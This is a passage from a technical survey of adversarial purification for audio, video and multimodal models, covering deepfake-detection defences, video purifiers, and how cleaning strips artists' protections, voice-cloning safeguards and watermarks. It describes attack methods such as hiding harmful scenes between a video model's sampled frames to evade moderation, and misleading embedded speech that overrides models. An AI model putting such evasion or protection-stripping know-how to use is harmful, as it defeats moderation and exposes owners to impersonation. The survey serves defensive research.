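Against non-adaptive attacks, DGAP had the best balance of clean and attacked error rates on all three detectors. The gain comes largely from leaving most recordings alone. When the researchers applied DGAP's strong cleaning to every recording in their development set, the error rate on unattacked speech rose to 6.3%, compared with 1.9% for milder cleaning. Errors on attacked speech also rose for every detector and attack, evidently because the extra cleaning removed more useful evidence than harmful perturbation.

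Protection also varied by detector. Under the non-adaptive attacks, DGAP's average error rate was 3.5% on a second detector and 18.8% on the third. WavePurifier's method of cleaning frequency bands separately, which had helped recover words, made little difference to deepfake detection. Added noise did much more harm here than in speaker verification, raising the third detector's error rate on unattacked recordings from 2.2% to 24.4%. The two studies may have used different amounts of noise, but noise seems to mask synthesis artefacts more easily than the features of a voice.

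An informed attacker can avoid strong cleaning by keeping the drop in score just below the threshold. DGAP flagged more than 90% of attacked recordings in the ordinary test but only about a third in the adaptive one. In the adaptive test, simple rounding did better than DGAP on AASIST. On the second detector, DGAP was slightly ahead, with an error rate of 13.3% compared with 14.2% for uniform diffusion cleaning. With only 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, differences of a point or two mean little.

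Even 25% may be optimistic. The adaptive attack used BPDA, the approximation that made DiffPure look much more robust than it was. Calculating an equal error rate also involves resetting the detector's threshold to suit the defence and the attack. A bank can't do that for each call, because it doesn't know which calls are attacks.

DGAP is also slow, taking about 8 seconds on average to process an unattacked recording for AASIST and 45 seconds for an attacked one. The researchers leave perturbations played through the air for future work, so DGAP's performance on a call made by holding a phone to a loudspeaker is unknown.

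### One call, three systems

None of these studies has shown that a purifier can preserve words, the speaker's identity and traces of synthesis together. AudioPure and WavePurifier focused first on preserving words. The PnP study measured identity, words and sound quality, but not whether a detector could still recognise a cloned voice after cleaning. The DGAP study measured only deepfake detection.

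PnP's training suggests why one purifier may struggle with all three. It rewards similarity between voices, so it doesn't directly protect a synthesis artefact that the verifier ignores. Training could also include a recogniser and a detector, but the objectives might conflict. A purifier can also remove something the speaker wanted to keep, such as the perturbations against voice cloning that *De-AntiFake* (2025) examines.

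The bank could instead keep the received call and make a separately cleaned copy for each program. This would keep one purifier's damage from reaching the other programs, though it would take more computing time. Separate copies wouldn't help if a phone app had cleaned the call before the bank received it. The attacker could also design one perturbation to mislead all three programs through their separate purifiers, which none of these studies tested.

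## Video and inputs that combine several media

Each audio study cleaned a single recording. A video contains many pictures of nearly the same scene, often with sound and captions as well. A defender might use the intact parts to repair the altered ones, but an attacker also has more places to make changes.

Suppose a grey wall has the value 120 in each of 24 frames. If an attacker raises it by 8 levels in half the frames and lowers it by 8 in the rest, averaging the frames gives 120 again. If the attacker raises it by 8 in all 24, the average is 128. Repetition therefore helps only when the attacker alters the frames inconsistently.

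Song, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, tested AdvIT, a detector that looks for frames that don't fit with the ones before them. It caught only 9% to 31% of attacked clips, depending on the attack, dataset and classifier. Several of the attacks kept their changes consistent over time, which left little mismatch to detect.

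A video also gives the attacker far more values to alter. The clips used in *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) have 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. Each clip therefore has about 4.8 million colour values, roughly 1,600 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. The paper also cites an attack that misleads video classifiers by altering a single frame.

### Why cleaning each frame separately fails

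The simplest way to extend an image purifier to video is to run it on every frame. But a purifier like DiffPure draws new random noise each time, so it might give the same patch of wall a pixel value of 117 in one frame, 124 in the next and 119 in the one after. Each frame looks fine alone, but the wall flickers when the video plays. Video classifiers use changes between frames to recognise actions, so the flicker can cause errors.

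Jiang and colleagues tested DiffPure on video with two diffusion models: an image model that denoises each frame separately and a video model that denoises the frames together. Accuracy on unattacked clips was 86.1% with the image model and 94.1% with the video model. Under an adaptive attack, it fell to 31.7% and 72.3%, respectively. The two models also differ in other ways, so flicker between frames may not explain the whole gap.

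The other problem is computing time. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. If the purifier takes 100 denoising steps per frame, the clip needs 24,000 runs of a large network. Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.1 seconds per picture for DiffPure, and at that rate cleaning the clip would take over 16 minutes.

Cleaning frames in groups is faster. VideoPure takes 8.5 seconds for 32 frames, so the ten-second clip would take about 68 seconds in eight groups, which is still too slow for live video.

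### Three ways to clean a clip

Song and colleagues' purifier, SecVid, adapts *compressive sensing*, a technique for rebuilding a signal from far fewer measurements than it has values. The technique needs a *sparse* representation of the signal, in which almost all the numbers are zero. One network converts each frame into such a representation. SecVid then replaces each short list of numbers in it with the nearest of 1,024 stored lists, much as a neural codec does, and a second network rebuilds the frame.

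SecVid processes frames one at a time, but it adds no random noise, so similar frames should give similar results. Its training also penalises flicker using *optical flow*, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. If a ball moves five pixels to the right, the program shifts it by the same amount in the first rebuilt frame, compares the result with the second, and trains the network to reduce any remaining difference.

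VideoPure uses a video diffusion model to clean all 32 frames of a clip together. It first adds noise that the model predicts, instead of random noise. When each frame gets its own predicted noise, denoising restores the clip so faithfully that the perturbation returns. VideoPure therefore copies the first frame's noise to every frame. In one test, this change alone raised accuracy under a non-adaptive attack from 36.6% to 94.1%.

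During denoising, VideoPure also adjusts the clip to reduce

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i \| W(z_{i+1}) - z_i \|_1 \;-\; \lambda_2 \| z - z_y \|_2$$

Here *z*ᵢ is frame *i* in the diffusion model's compressed form, and *W* shifts the next frame back along the optical flow. The first term penalises flicker. The second has a minus sign, so it rewards moving the cleaned clip, *z*, away from the received one, *z*ᵧ. The recovery formula does the opposite, since its alteration model favours originals close to the received input.

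VideoPure takes six denoising steps and classifies seven versions of the clip, one from each stage. The category with the most votes wins.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FMVP*, argue that a network trained to turn attacked clips directly into clean ones tends to leave the perturbation in place, because the two are so similar. Their purifier first replaces about half the colour values, chosen at random, with noise. It then fills them in using *flow matching*, which trains a network to predict the direction from a damaged clip *x*₀ to the clean clip *x*₁ along a straight line:

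$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

If noise has set one value to 0.9 and the clean value is 0.4, the direction is −0.5, and ten steps of −0.05 reach the clean value. In use, the purifier doesn't have the clean clip, so the network has to infer the direction from the values that the mask left unchanged. A straight path needs few steps. With ten steps, FMVP takes 1.4 seconds per clip, compared with 36 seconds for DiffPure on the same hardware.

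### Accuracy with and without informed attackers

Song and colleagues tested SecVid on 3,911 attacked clips from UCF-101 and HMDB-51, two collections of short videos of human actions. They used five kinds of attack and two classifiers, C3D and I3D. The classifiers correctly labelled between 79% and 100% of the attacked clips with SecVid, depending on the combination, compared with between 54% and 71% with DiffPure. SecVid lowered C3D's accuracy on ordinary UCF-101 clips from 78.3% to 73.7%.

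None of the five attacks took SecVid into account. In another test, which the paper describes as adaptive, a square of random noise covered 5% of each frame, and accuracy was between 72% and 89%. But the researchers didn't use SecVid to design the noise, so the test doesn't show how well SecVid would do against an informed attacker.

Jiang and colleagues tested VideoPure against adaptive attacks. They used two classifiers, Non-local and SlowFast, and about 100 clips each from UCF-101 and Kinetics-400, a larger set of action videos. The attack budget was 4/255. TT is an attack designed for video that combines gradients from several reorderings of the frames.

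| Attack on VideoPure | Non-local, UCF-101 | SlowFast, UCF-101 | Non-local, Kinetics | SlowFast, Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ignoring the purifier | 94.1% | 75.2% | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| PGD with BPDA | 100% | 90.1% | 98.0% | 91.0% |
| PGD with DiffAttack | 89.1% | 63.4% | 81.0% | 71.0% |
| TT, ignoring the purifier | 55.4% | 68.3% | 61.0% | 66.0% |
| TT with BPDA | 80.2% | 85.1% | 73.0% | 82.0% |

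The attacks were less successful with BPDA, which accounts for the purifier, than without it. As in the codec tests, this suggests that the BPDA attacks were faulty. VideoPure is designed to make its output differ from the input clip, so BPDA's approximation probably gives the attacker misleading gradients.

Another result supports the same conclusion. When the researchers raised the perturbation budget to 16/255, accuracy fell to 73.3% under ordinary PGD but stayed at 100% under PGD with BPDA.

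The lowest figure in each column is a better guide, since an informed attacker could choose any of these attacks. Those figures put VideoPure's accuracy at 55% to 66% at most. This is still a large improvement on the undefended classifiers' 4% to 12%, but a stronger attack might lower VideoPure's accuracy further. Under AutoAttack with BPDA, its accuracy was 73.3% on 30 clips, and one part of that attack took 10.3 hours per clip.

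The consistency term contributed little to these results. Under PGD, removing it changed nothing. Under TT, including it raised accuracy from 51.4% to 55.4% when the attack ignored the purifier, but lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 80.2% when the attack used BPDA. Most of the apparent protection against informed attackers came from pushing the clip away from its received version, which is also the step most likely to have made the attacker's gradients unreliable.

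FMVP was tested against a stronger adaptive attack, DiffHammer, which was designed for diffusion purifiers and averages over their randomness. Tang and colleagues trained three versions of FMVP, one on clips attacked with PGD, one on clips attacked with CW, which searches for very small perturbations, and one only on clean clips with noise added. The table gives the share of successfully attacked clips that C3D labelled correctly after cleaning, averaged over UCF-101 and HMDB-51.

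| Purifier | PGD | CW | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVP trained on PGD | 87.5% | 81.0% | 22.0% |
| FMVP trained on CW | 78.5% | 89.5% | 17.5% |
| FMVP trained on noise | 83.5% | 85.5% | 32.0% |
| DiffPure | 72.5% | 81.5% | 8.5% |

Each version trained on an attack did best against that attack, but the version trained on noise did best against DiffHammer. The informed attacker still beat the noise-trained version about two-thirds of the time.

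FMVP also recovers the correct decision better than it recovers the video. After PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255, the clips purified by the PGD-trained version had a PSNR of about 29.6 dB, a typical error of 8.4 brightness levels. The attack could change each value by at most 8 levels. The purified clips were therefore typically further from the originals than the attacked clips were, as with DiffPure on photographs.

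### Frames that the model never receives

Models that answer questions about video usually process only a sample of the frames. If a model samples 32 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video, the frames are about 19 seconds apart, and a five-second violent scene can fall between them. An attacker can therefore get that scene past a moderation system without adding a perturbation.

*Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences, including DiffPure and VideoPure, against observation-level attacks. Some of these attacks kept harmful scenes out of the sampled frames. Others put a harmful clip in every frame, either in a small window or as a transparent overlay. A person could easily see the clip, but the models often failed to detect it because they compress each frame so heavily.

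The researchers used only videos that had fooled the undefended model, so any detection was an improvement. Across 825 combinations of model, defence, attack and type of content, most detection rates were below 10%. VideoPure's highest detection rate was 31%. The choice of defence explained only 3.1% of the variation in detection rates, while the choice of model explained 25.4%.

A purifier cannot restore a scene that the sampling step has already dropped. VideoPure's optical flow also relies on continuous motion between consecutive frames, but frames taken many seconds apart may show different scenes. Cleaning the whole video before sampling would avoid this, but VideoPure would take over an hour to clean a ten-minute video.

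These attacks also differ from the ones that purifiers are meant to undo, because the harmful scene is real content that people can see. Removing it would be the wrong response. The model instead needs to process more of the video or keep more detail from each frame.

### Cleaning a picture and adding text

Many models take a picture and a question together. CoDefend (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) changes both. It cleans the picture with a diffusion-based image editor trained on pairs of attacked and clean pictures. A language model then writes a short prefix for the user's question. To train this language model, the researchers searched for prefixes that helped two open models answer correctly and used them as examples.

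In one test, an attack reduced the accuracy of the model BLIP-2 on questions about pictures to 31.3%. DiffPure raised it to 46.9%, CoDefend's image purifier to 62.5%, and the purifier and prefix together to 65.6%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 32 pictures, in which case adding the prefix produced one more correct answer.

The prefix was less reliable against attacks that CoDefend had not trained on. For another model, BLIP, the image purifier raised accuracy under one such attack from 53.5% to 89.0%, but adding the prefix lowered it to 82.7%. Under two other such attacks, the prefix cancelled the purifier's gain or left accuracy lower than with no defence.

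CoDefend and DiffPure both stopped every targeted attack from producing the attacker's chosen output, but this didn't always restore the right answer. Under one unfamiliar attack, BLIP-2 answered only 41.1% of questions correctly with CoDefend, compared with 37.1% without a defence. On unattacked pictures, CoDefend lowered a score for how well captions match pictures by 4% to 6%, compared with 10% to 17% for DiffPure.

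The paper reports no adaptive test, so CoDefend's accuracy against an informed attacker is unknown.

*Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses text to guide the repair. It makes small changes to the picture so that the model's representation of it moves closer to the description of its likely label and further from that of the closest rival label. However, the method has to guess the likely label from the attacked picture. It averages the guess over several altered copies, but if the guess is still wrong, the repair will push the picture towards the wrong label.

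### Checking one channel against another

A defender can also compare channels without repairing them. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to caption the received picture and an image generator to make a new picture from the caption, then compares the two pictures. If a perturbation makes the model describe a dog as a bus, the generator produces a bus, which doesn't match the dog in the received picture. The comparison uses the internal features of several image models, because even a correct caption produces a picture with different pixels.

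In tests with equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, a version of MirrorCheck that picks its models at random correctly classified 67% to 99% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worst on MiniGPT-4, where several other detectors reached 85%. It normally takes about 15 seconds per picture, though using fewer generation steps can cut this to 1.2 seconds.

Fares and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that used a small network to approximate the step from caption to generator. With seven or more image models, detection accuracy stayed above 98%, but the test used only ten picture-target pairs. Detection also worked about as well as, or better than, it did under ordinary attacks on the same captioning model, so the adaptive attack may have been weak, as with VideoPure.

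A mismatch may mean that the attacker misled the captioning model, or that the generator drew a correct caption badly. MirrorCheck can reject the dog picture, but it doesn't supply a correct caption or a clean picture.

The problem is harder when the sender supplies both channels. If the voice in a video says "turn left" and the subtitle reads "turn right", someone could have altered either one or made an honest mistake. A program that compares a transcript with a speaker's lip movements would also find a mismatch in every dubbed film.

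Mismatches between sound and picture are still useful for finding forgeries. *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection via Forgery-aware Audio-Visual Adaptation* (2025) reports that detectors using both sound and picture worked better on unfamiliar datasets than those using only the picture. The paper's detector did worse after video compression, which damages the movement information needed to compare the two.

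Correcting an error takes more redundancy than detecting one. If two copies of a bit differ, at least one has changed, but a third copy is needed to identify which by majority vote, and this works only if just one has changed. A video with speech, subtitles and visible lip movements might offer three versions of the same sentence. But an attacker who edits the speech and subtitles to match would make the majority wrong, and subtitles that software generated from the speech would repeat any error in it.

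Current models don't reliably use one channel to correct another. *SoundBreak (2026)* found that perturbing only the audio could make models that take in sound, video and text give wrong answers, although attacks designed for one model often failed on others. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning (2026)* added misleading speech to videos. The attack still succeeded 58.8% of the time when the model was told to ignore instructions embedded in the video. Training on videos with misleading speech worked better. The paper leaves consistency checks between channels for future work.

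*Safety in Embodied AI (2026)*, a survey, describes research in which adversarial training on a single channel made a model less robust to attacks on the others. One response is to train on attacks against several channels at once. The survey also describes MMCert, a defence that mathematically guarantees a model's answer won't change if an attacker's alterations to each channel stay within set limits. MMCert doesn't restore the altered channels.

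## When cleaning removes protections and watermarks

The perturbations described so far came from attackers, but owners add them too. An artist can perturb a painting before posting it so that image generators fail to imitate its style, and a podcaster can perturb a recording so that a program fails to clone the voice. These *protective perturbations* work the same way as hostile ones, and the file doesn't record who made a change or why, so a purifier that removes faint hostile changes will tend to remove protective ones too.

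### How owners use perturbations

In a survey of such protections for images and video, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, express the owner's aim as two conditions:

$$d(x, T(x)) \le \epsilon, \qquad F(g(T(x))) \ne y$$

Here *x* is the original and *T*(*x*) is the protected version. The first condition limits the difference between them, because the owner still wants people to enjoy the picture. In the second condition, *F* is the program the owner wants to stop, *y* is the output it should produce, and *g* is whatever happens to the file after release, such as compression or purification.

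Protections interfere with different steps. PhotoGuard, an early protection, changes a photograph's pixels so that an image editor's internal code for it resembles the code for a plain grey picture, and the editor then works from the wrong content. Protections such as Glaze and Mist spoil what a generator learns when someone trains it on several of an artist's works, which is the usual way to imitate a style. A voice-cloning program describes the voice in a few seconds of speech as a list of numbers, and a protection that changes this list makes the clone sound like someone else.

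Zhang and colleagues also cover filters against face recognition, pictures altered to be useless as training data, and CAPTCHAs (puzzles websites use to keep out bots) altered to confuse automated solvers.

### The owner has to move first

Informed attackers often defeat purifiers, but owners who perturb their own files can't count on the same advantage. An attacker who targets a bank's purifier can study it before choosing a perturbation, and can try again if the first attempt fails. An owner has to choose the perturbation before releasing the file and can't change copies that other people have already downloaded. Anyone who wants to remove the perturbation can try one purifier after another, including ones developed after the file's release.

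Most of the protections in the survey have been tested only against attackers who ignored the protection or barely adapted to it. Safeguards against editing and impersonation by ready-made generators have been tested more rigorously. Of these 34 safeguards, 18 were tested against countermeasures aimed at the protection, which weakened some of them. Of 15 methods meant to stop people from training generators on protected pictures, the survey classes two as resistant to purification.

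### Protected pictures after cleaning

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six protections on 2,100 editing tasks. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to edit the original, protected and cleaned versions of each picture. The table gives the PSNR between each edit and the one made from the original, so a higher score means the protection interfered less. The cleaned scores are for the better of the two purifiers they built.

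| Protection | Edit of protected picture | Edit after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.7 dB | 18.5 dB |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 dB | 19.4 dB |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 dB | 19.3 dB |
| Mist | 14.6 dB | 17.9 dB |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 dB | 17.5 dB |
| SDS | 16.0 dB | 19.1 dB |
| None | – | 19.6 dB |

Cleaning changes an unprotected picture too, so 19.6 dB is roughly the best score this purifier could reach. With three of the protections, it came within half a decibel of that. Even 19.6 dB means a typical difference of about 27 brightness levels, so the edits differed considerably from those made from the originals, though a forger needs only a convincing edit.

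Zhao and colleagues also regard these protections as about the strongest an owner would accept, since the budget of 16/255 left the protected pictures noticeably distorted. When they halved the budget, the protections interfered less even before cleaning.

Style protection failed more completely. The researchers trained a generator on the styles of three artists and used an image classifier to check whether its pictures belonged to the right genre. When it learned from protected artworks, 1% to 17% of its pictures did, depending on the protection. When those artworks were cleaned first, 98% or more did, close to the 99.7% for unprotected artworks.

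Sometimes no deliberate cleaning was necessary. Ordinary JPEG compression restored part of the editing quality. Five widely used editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, could edit protected pictures about as well as unprotected ones, although the evidence is a set of example pictures. The perturbations had targeted an older version of Stable Diffusion.

A perturbation that fails to mislead one classifier stays in the picture and might still mislead another. An editor produces a new picture, so an editor that resists the perturbation may also erase it. A user could therefore remove an artist's protection without knowing it was there.

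However, three of the protections badly distorted the output of a newer editor, Step1X-Edit, after Zhao and colleagues rebuilt them to target it. Cleaning then reduced a standard measure of that distortion by more than half.

### Protected voices after cleaning

*De-AntiFake* reports a similar result for three voice protections and six cloning programs. The researchers used only recordings whose clones could fool at least one speaker verifier when the speech was unprotected. When the recordings were protected, one verifier accepted 4% to 16% of the clones on average, depending on the protection. After AudioPure cleaned the recordings, the same verifier accepted 45% to 78%.

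Wu and colleagues built AudioPure as a defence, but here it helps the person making the fake. A newer purifier, designed for cloning, raised the acceptance rate to between 76% and 86%. In a listening test with 20 people, clones made from recordings cleaned this way also sounded more like the real speaker.

The researchers then built protective perturbations with full knowledge of the newer purifier. The verifier still accepted more than 80% of the clones after cleaning, which suggests that even an owner who knew the purifier would struggle to prevent cloning. But the researchers relied on BPDA and the adjoint method, both of which had made DiffPure look more robust than it was. A protection built with exact gradients might survive better, though its owner would still have to guess before release which purifier someone would later use.

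### Removing a protection without recovering the speech

Cleaning can defeat a protection without recovering the original recording. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, October 2025) examines perturbations that hide a speaker's identity from recognition software. It compares cleaning methods that have no knowledge of the protection, programs trained on pairs of protected and original recordings, and a remover trained together with the protection.

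Of the two protections in the table, method A calculates a perturbation for each recording step by step, while method B uses a trained network to produce one in a single pass. The error rate is a speaker recogniser's equal error rate, which was 1.2% on the original recordings. The match is a signal-to-noise ratio that counts any remaining difference from the original as noise. Chen and colleagues treat a match above 50 dB as restoration of the original.

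| Recording | A: error rate | A: match | B: error rate | B: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 56.7% | 31.2 dB | 18.6% | 32.4 dB |
| Cleaned with no knowledge of the protection | 13.0% | 23.9 dB | 4.9% | 24.1 dB |
| Cleaned by a program trained on examples | 30.7% | 35.1 dB | 1.2% | 42.6 dB |
| Cleaned by the jointly trained remover | – | – | 1.2% | 50.3 dB |

These figures are for male speakers and the recogniser that the perturbations targeted. A second recogniser made fewer errors on the protected speech, and cleaning reduced its errors too.

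With method A, cleaning without any knowledge of the protection removed most of its effect but moved the recording further from the original. The remaining difference had more than five times the energy of the perturbation. The program trained on examples brought the recording closer to the original but left the recogniser with more than twice as many errors. Correct decisions and the original signal are two of the three goals of recovery, and the method that did better on one did worse on the other. Yao found the same conflict in photographs.

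Protection and cleaning had little effect on the third goal, meaning. A speech recogniser's word error rate was 4.1% on the originals, 4.8% on speech protected by method A, and 4.7% after the uninformed cleaning.

Cleaning can expose a speaker whose recording was altered to prevent identification, even if the cleaned recording sounds worse and the original signal can't be recovered. Someone who wants to identify the voice needs only the recogniser's correct decision, which is much easier to recover than the signal.

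Only the jointly trained remover restored the recording itself. An owner could use it to publish a protected recording and let chosen people undo the protection. The survey describes similar schemes for photographs, including StyleAdv, which restores a protected face for people who hold the right cryptographic key. As with recovery watermarks, the owner arranges the restoration before release.

It is difficult to stop other people from removing the protection. A program trained only on examples also brought the error rate for method B back to 1.2%, and anyone who can run a protection program on their own recordings can make such examples.

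### How protectors have responded

Some protectors design their perturbations to survive purification. Others replace faint noise with natural-looking changes, such as digital make-up that misleads a face recogniser. Make-up is consistent with a purifier's prior, so the purifier will probably leave it in place. This can suit someone posting a selfie, but not a painter, because it would visibly change the painting.

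A different approach, from October 2026, makes an editor copy its input. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying as Defense*, target editors that work from a photograph and a written instruction. Each part of the new picture draws on three sources: the instruction, the unfinished picture and the photograph. The editor gives each source a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

$$a_{\text{text}} + a_{\text{picture}} + a_{\text{photo}} = 1$$

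The perturbation raises the photograph's weight in the editor's early layers. If that weight reaches 0.95, the instruction and the unfinished picture share the remaining 0.05, and the editor mostly reproduces the photograph. An earlier protection, DeContext, lowered the photograph's weight instead, so the editor often followed the instruction but made little use of the photograph.

On two editors, with a budget of 12/255, the method cut the average share of successful edits from 81.4% to 24.0%, while DeContext cut it to 43.0%. For full-body photographs, only 5.1% of edits succeeded on one editor, but 56.4% did on the other, where a rival protection did better. A vision-language model judged which edits had succeeded.

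The method works against newer editors that older protections did not affect, but Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test whether the protection survives purification, compression, resizing or added noise. They also needed full access to the editor, which owners don't have for most commercial services.

In the survey, Zhang and colleagues argue that the field should stop promising absolute prevention and instead measure the burden a protection imposes. By that standard, owners are currently at a disadvantage. Copying as Defense takes 11 to 13 minutes to protect one picture, while the purifier that Zhao and colleagues tested takes about a minute to clean one. These times come from different protections and possibly different hardware, so the comparison is rough.

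### Cleaning and watermarks

Hidden watermarks face the same threat, even those not designed to stop a model from doing anything. A photographer may use one to prove ownership, and an AI company may use one to mark pictures its generator made. A diffusion purifier can remove some of these marks because it redraws the picture, as the regeneration attacks described earlier do.

Less drastic processing can do similar damage. Qiu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Durability*, applied 20 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, compression and rotation, to pictures from eight generators. Detection accuracy for four watermarks fell from 80–100% to 8–37%. The results show that these older watermarks were fragile, though newer designs may hold up better. They can't be used to predict the effect of purification, because many of the corruptions were much heavier than a purifier's changes.

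Cleaning text can also remove watermarks. In one common scheme, a language model favours words from a list that changes with the preceding word, and a detector counts how many of those words appear. After changes ranging from typing errors to paraphrasing, detection accuracy for this watermark fell from at least 98% to between 15% and 71%, depending on the model. A defence that paraphrases every message could therefore erase the watermark, but restoring "ßitcöin" to "Bitcoin" should do it little harm because the choice of words stays the same.

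A platform that cleans every upload and publishes the result could protect its own models while deleting evidence of who made a picture or whether AI generated it. Gentler cleaning doesn't fully solve this, because if a purifier leaves enough hidden detail for a watermark to survive, an attacker may be able to hide a perturbation in the same kind of detail.

The platform could read the watermarks before cleaning and add them back afterwards, but only if it has the programs and keys. It can't restore a private mark that only the photographer can read.

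### Cleaning a working copy

Like the bank that keeps the received call, the platform could store each upload unchanged. It could run its moderation model on a cleaned temporary copy, delete that copy afterwards, and publish the original. The published file would keep its watermarks, and a signed provenance record would still match the file's contents. If someone disputed a moderation decision, a reviewer could examine what the user uploaded.

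The case for this arrangement is based on reasoning rather than a measured trial, and the arrangement has two limits. The first is that the published file still contains any hostile perturbation. People can view the file safely, but another company's AI model would need its own purifier to read it safely.

Keeping the original doesn't help an owner if the service makes something new from the cleaned copy. Suppose an image-editing service cleans a protected photograph and then edits the result. The original is intact on the server, but the protection has failed, and the edited picture may carry no watermark.

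The effect on the owner depends on how the service uses the cleaned copy. Checking a cleaned holiday photograph for violent content does the person in it no harm, but passing it to a face-recognition service could identify someone who had added a perturbation to prevent that. A purifier can't distinguish between these uses, so the platform would have to restrict which of its systems may read cleaned copies.
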